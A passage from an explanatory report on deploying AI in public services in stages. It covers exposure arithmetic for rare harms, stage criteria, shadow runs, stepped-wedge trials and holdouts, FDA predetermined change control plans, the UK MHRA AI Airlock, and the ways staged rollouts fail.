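or 25 times less.

For a rare harm, the number of people exposed matters more than the length of the trial. If the system seriously injures three people per million each year, a country of 10 million needs about 1 million person-years of use for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Six months with 1 percent of the population and six months with 10 percent provide only 0.55 million. If the government then launches everywhere, an injury will probably have appeared within about two more weeks. An immediate full launch would probably have revealed one within five weeks, after the same total exposure.

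The government could find this harm before the full launch by staying at 10 percent for a year, or by adding two months at 30 percent. About as many people would be injured before anyone noticed, but most of the country would still be working the old way.

Some faults may not appear until after the last stage. If a fault takes three years to appear, a year of staging reduces the exposure only from 30 million person-years to about 20.6 million. Errors in placing pupils could easily take that long. Some problems also arise only at full scale, for example when pupils across the country learn which phrases earn higher marks from the marking software. Staging works best against faults that are fairly common and appear within months.

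### Setting the terms of each stage

The table shows an invented plan for software that ranks emergency patients in 200 hospitals.

| Stage | Length | Results needed to go on | Results that send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, rankings hidden from staff | 3 months | Software misses no more urgent patients than nurses do | More misses in any age group: repair and repeat |
| 4 hospitals, in use | 6 months | Urgent patients wait no longer, and nurses can still rank without the software | A death that reviewers trace to a ranking: hide the rankings again |
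| 20 hospitals, in use | 12 months | The same results in ordinary hospitals | 10 percent more injuries than in comparison hospitals: return to 4 |
| 190 hospitals, with 10 kept without it | 2 years, renewable | The same results at each renewal | The same rise in injuries: return to 20 |

A stage needs to be large enough to reveal the smallest fault the ministry wants to detect, and small faults take thousands of cases to see. It also needs to be small enough for the fallback to cover. If the ministry could send experienced nurses to at most 20 hospitals at once, it couldn't quickly withdraw the AI from 40. It would do better to keep the stage at 20 hospitals and run it for twice as long.

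The ministry should write down the results it requires, and the period over which it will measure them, before anyone has seen the data. Octopath, a British system that helps detect cancer in tissue samples, found about 91 percent of the cases it should have, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator. A provider that could choose the period afterwards would choose a week with good results.

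Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, because a faulty system with a 20 percent chance of passing each attempt has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three. The ministry should therefore use new cases each time, count the failures, and ask what the provider changed between attempts.

The people who judge the results should have no stake in the outcome. This rules out the provider, the managers who promised savings and probably the doctors running the pilot. A small panel from outside the pilot hospitals could include an emergency doctor, a statistician and a patient representative. It should get the data directly from the hospitals, and a minister who overrules the panel should have to publish her reasons.

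Permission for each stage should end on a fixed date unless the panel renews it. This gives a hospital a reason to send its data, whereas with open-ended permission it could keep using the software without ever sending any. If permission lapses, the hospital should return to the previous stage at a pace its nurses can manage, because switching the software off overnight could harm patients over late paperwork.

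A system can also expand without reaching new hospitals. An MHRA workshop considered whether clinicians could, in stages, less often confirm the results of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by urgency. This could greatly change the risk to patients even if the model stayed the same. A panel that only counts hospitals would miss this, so the panel should treat each reduction in human checking as a separate stage.

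### What each comparison reveals

In a *shadow run*, the AI processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The makers of TORTUS, which writes up notes from recorded consultations, used one to check two safety features that had worked in offline tests. The feature that removed invented content also worked on real consultations. The other, meant to stop users from manipulating the system into doing things outside its purpose, made no significant difference because real users weren't trying to do this. Even so, about 20 percent of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's purpose with safeguards on, compared with 39 percent without them. Tests that concentrated on hostile users would have missed most of this content.

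A shadow run can't show what staff will do with the output. It also has to be done before they depend on the system, as researchers found with Epic's sepsis model.

A *stepped-wedge trial* tests the AI with staff using it. Every site eventually gets the AI, but the organisers draw lots to decide the order. With 20 hospitals, four might join every three months, and researchers compare each hospital with its own past and with those still waiting. Suppose all the hospitals start with 10 dangerous delays per 1,000 patients. The rate falls to 8 in the hospitals that join in April, but it also falls to 8.5 in those still waiting, because winter is over. The AI has then probably prevented only about 0.5 delays per 1,000 patients.

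Drawing lots also keeps the most eager hospitals from all going first, and it shares a limited number of trainers fairly. But the comparison ends when the last hospitals join, so the trial won't reveal a loss of skill that takes three years to appear. From the start, the organisers also promise every hospital the AI, so they should say in advance which results would cancel the remaining steps.

A permanent *holdout* continues the comparison after the rest of the service has adopted the AI. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals with a faulty cancer aid, reading 5 percent of scans without the aid would provide about 1,000 confirmed cancers a year for comparison. Detecting the rise in missed cancers from 10 to 12 percent would then take just under two years.

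Where to put the holdout depends on what the service wants to learn. If every hospital reads some scans without the AI, all its radiologists get some practice. If a few hospitals do without it entirely, they also keep the old forms, staffing and routines, and other hospitals can learn from them in a shutdown. Schools need a holdout that never uses the AI to detect slow effects on learning, because a pupil who uses the program every other month can't be counted in either group. Pupils in the holdout may still use chatbots at home, which would hide some of the difference between using the official program and using no AI.

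If the AI is good, a service can limit the harm to people in the holdout by keeping the group small and ending the holdout for any use where the benefit is large and well established.

### Pre-approved changes in the United States

A deployment that has passed every stage can become risky again when the provider updates the model. In the United States, makers of AI medical devices normally have to apply to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can avoid applying for each change by getting a *predetermined change control plan* approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects.

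The December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance gives the example of an imaginary intensive care alarm whose maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms. The maker may release the new version without another application if false alarms fall and the share of real emergencies it catches stays within an agreed margin. If the new version can also predict emergencies, the maker needs a new application before advertising that ability.

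If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the version. The maker may test again if the cause had nothing to do with the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the product seized.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, was updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, in patients whose data had not been used in training. The maker also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

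These plans have to say whether a change will reach every device or only some, but a maker may still send a successful version to every hospital on the same day. Hospitals can add their own stages. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes a sequence in which a hospital tests an update locally, releases it to a few users (a "canary" deployment), monitors it more closely than usual, and only then gives it to everyone. The sequence includes preset triggers for returning to the previous version.

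Some evidence supports treating every update with suspicion. RAPS's *Higher recall risk for PMA approved devices* describes a study of 373 high-risk medical devices and the 10,776 changes their makers submitted. Devices with more changes a year had a higher risk of recall. The study was not about AI, and devices that already had problems may have needed more changes.

Few makers use change plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. The researchers probably selected the devices differently, but in both counts the great majority had no plan.

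Doctors may also not notice that the software they use has changed under a plan. Among the plans that specified how users would learn of a change, 70 percent relied at least partly on the label or instructions, and only 33 percent included a notice in the software itself.

The FDA does not require makers to have a tested way of reversing an update. The 2024 edition of its guidance only suggests that they consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version, "if applicable". Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, lists rollback criteria among the procedures that makers should describe under the 2025 edition. But describing a procedure doesn't prove that it works, and the earlier version is still AI. A maker could follow the guidance fully without anyone checking whether a hospital's doctors can work without the software.

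### The AI Airlock in the United Kingdom

Review before launch misses many faults, even in devices that regulators examine closely. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the United States over the last decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent set of features that distinguished those devices from the others.

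The MHRA created the AI Airlock in April 2024 to examine medical AI with its makers while the rules were still developing. It accepted five of 40 applicants for the pilot, and four finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. For the second phase, it accepted seven products from 51 applications. Four of these, including Octopath and DeepX AI, went only through simulation workshops, in which experts discussed how the rules would apply. The Airlock is therefore mainly a way for the regulator to learn, and completing it doesn't entitle a product to be used in more hospitals.

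NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts the summaries that patients get when they leave hospital, shows how a stage can have an automatic block. Under its change plan, the tool has to pass checks before the model gets new instructions or new reference data, or is replaced by a different one. The checks cover measures such as how much content the tool invents and how much it leaves out. If it fails, the change can't go ahead. The team uses the same measures to monitor the tool in daily use, so a problem there can also stop a planned change.

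This approach is of limited use for another product, Eye2Gene, which helps identify inherited eye diseases. There are few patients, and genetic tests often can't confirm the diagnosis, so a stage could go on for years without producing enough confirmed cases to judge it.

An outside evaluation of the Airlock found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to produce clearer rules. Technical experts also thought six months was too short for testing, which they said should take up to a year. These findings concern how well the Airlock works for companies and regulators, and it is too early to tell whether patients are any safer.

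The MHRA report recommends guidance on rollback arrangements, but MHRA says the report isn't formal guidance, and the Airlock doesn't require makers to have a tested rollback procedure. Like the MHRA report, *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* addresses rollback, proposing that stopping or rollback rules be set in advance for devices that get early access to the market.

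### How stages fail

Pilots tend to take place where people want them. Suppose the triage software ranks 50 in every 1,000 patients wrongly. Enthusiastic nurses in the pilot check it carefully and catch 80 percent of these mistakes, so 10 get through. Busy nurses elsewhere catch 40 percent, so 30 get through. The pilot's result depends on the nurses' enthusiasm as much as on the software, and it understates how many mistakes will get through elsewhere. The ministry could choose pilot hospitals by lot and make sure at least one is short of staff.

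The same decline can happen within a hospital once the novelty wears off. Participants in an MHRA workshop warned that people check less as a product proves reliable. They may stop checking a product like TORTUS, which has a precision of 98.9 percent. Workshop participants also suggested monitoring how long users spend reviewing the output and how much they edit it. A fall in both could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped reading, so someone has to check a sample of the work.

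Deploying in stages also fails if nobody is willing to stop a deployment. The results of Robodebt's pilot should have stopped the scheme, but it started on schedule. By the later stages, managers have trained staff, signed contracts and announced savings, so a panel that objects has to disappoint people who are counting on the system. A panel's record can reveal the problem. If one system in five has a serious fault, the chance that 30 in a row are sound is about one in 800, so a panel that has approved 30 in a row has almost certainly let some faulty ones through.

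Managers may dismantle the old system before the last stage has begun. For example, when the triage software reaches 20 hospitals, the ministry might close the national course that trains nurses to rank patients, because it expects the other 180 hospitals to adopt the software too. Patients would notice no change at first, but if the software did badly in the final stage two years later, hospitals that needed to return to the old system would have no trained nurses to hire.

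To prevent this, the ministry could decide separately whether to dismantle each part of the old system, and only after the previous stage has succeeded. It would then have to pay for the old and new systems at once, a cost similar to that of keeping a reserve. It could also require one hospital at each stage to go back to ranking by hand for a week before the panel allows the next stage. If that hospital struggles, the ministry learns, while it has only a few hospitals to rescue, that it has no way back.

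If the launch date is fixed, evidence of problems can't delay the launch. South Korea's education ministry set the date for its AI textbooks first and skipped the pilot. A minister who has promised a launch date can still keep part of the promise by letting the number of schools vary. For example, she could commit to starting in September in every school that is ready, and delay the rest.

In war, a deadline can be a good reason to skip a stage. In the two-period example, suppose a sound system would bring £200 million of benefit in the first year instead of £50 million, as a defence against drones might during heavy attacks. The army would then give up £150 million by waiting, to avoid an expected loss of £60 million, so it should deploy now. But the permission to skip the stage should lapse after a few months. Otherwise the army may still be using an untested system after the attacks have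 stopped, when it would have time to test it.
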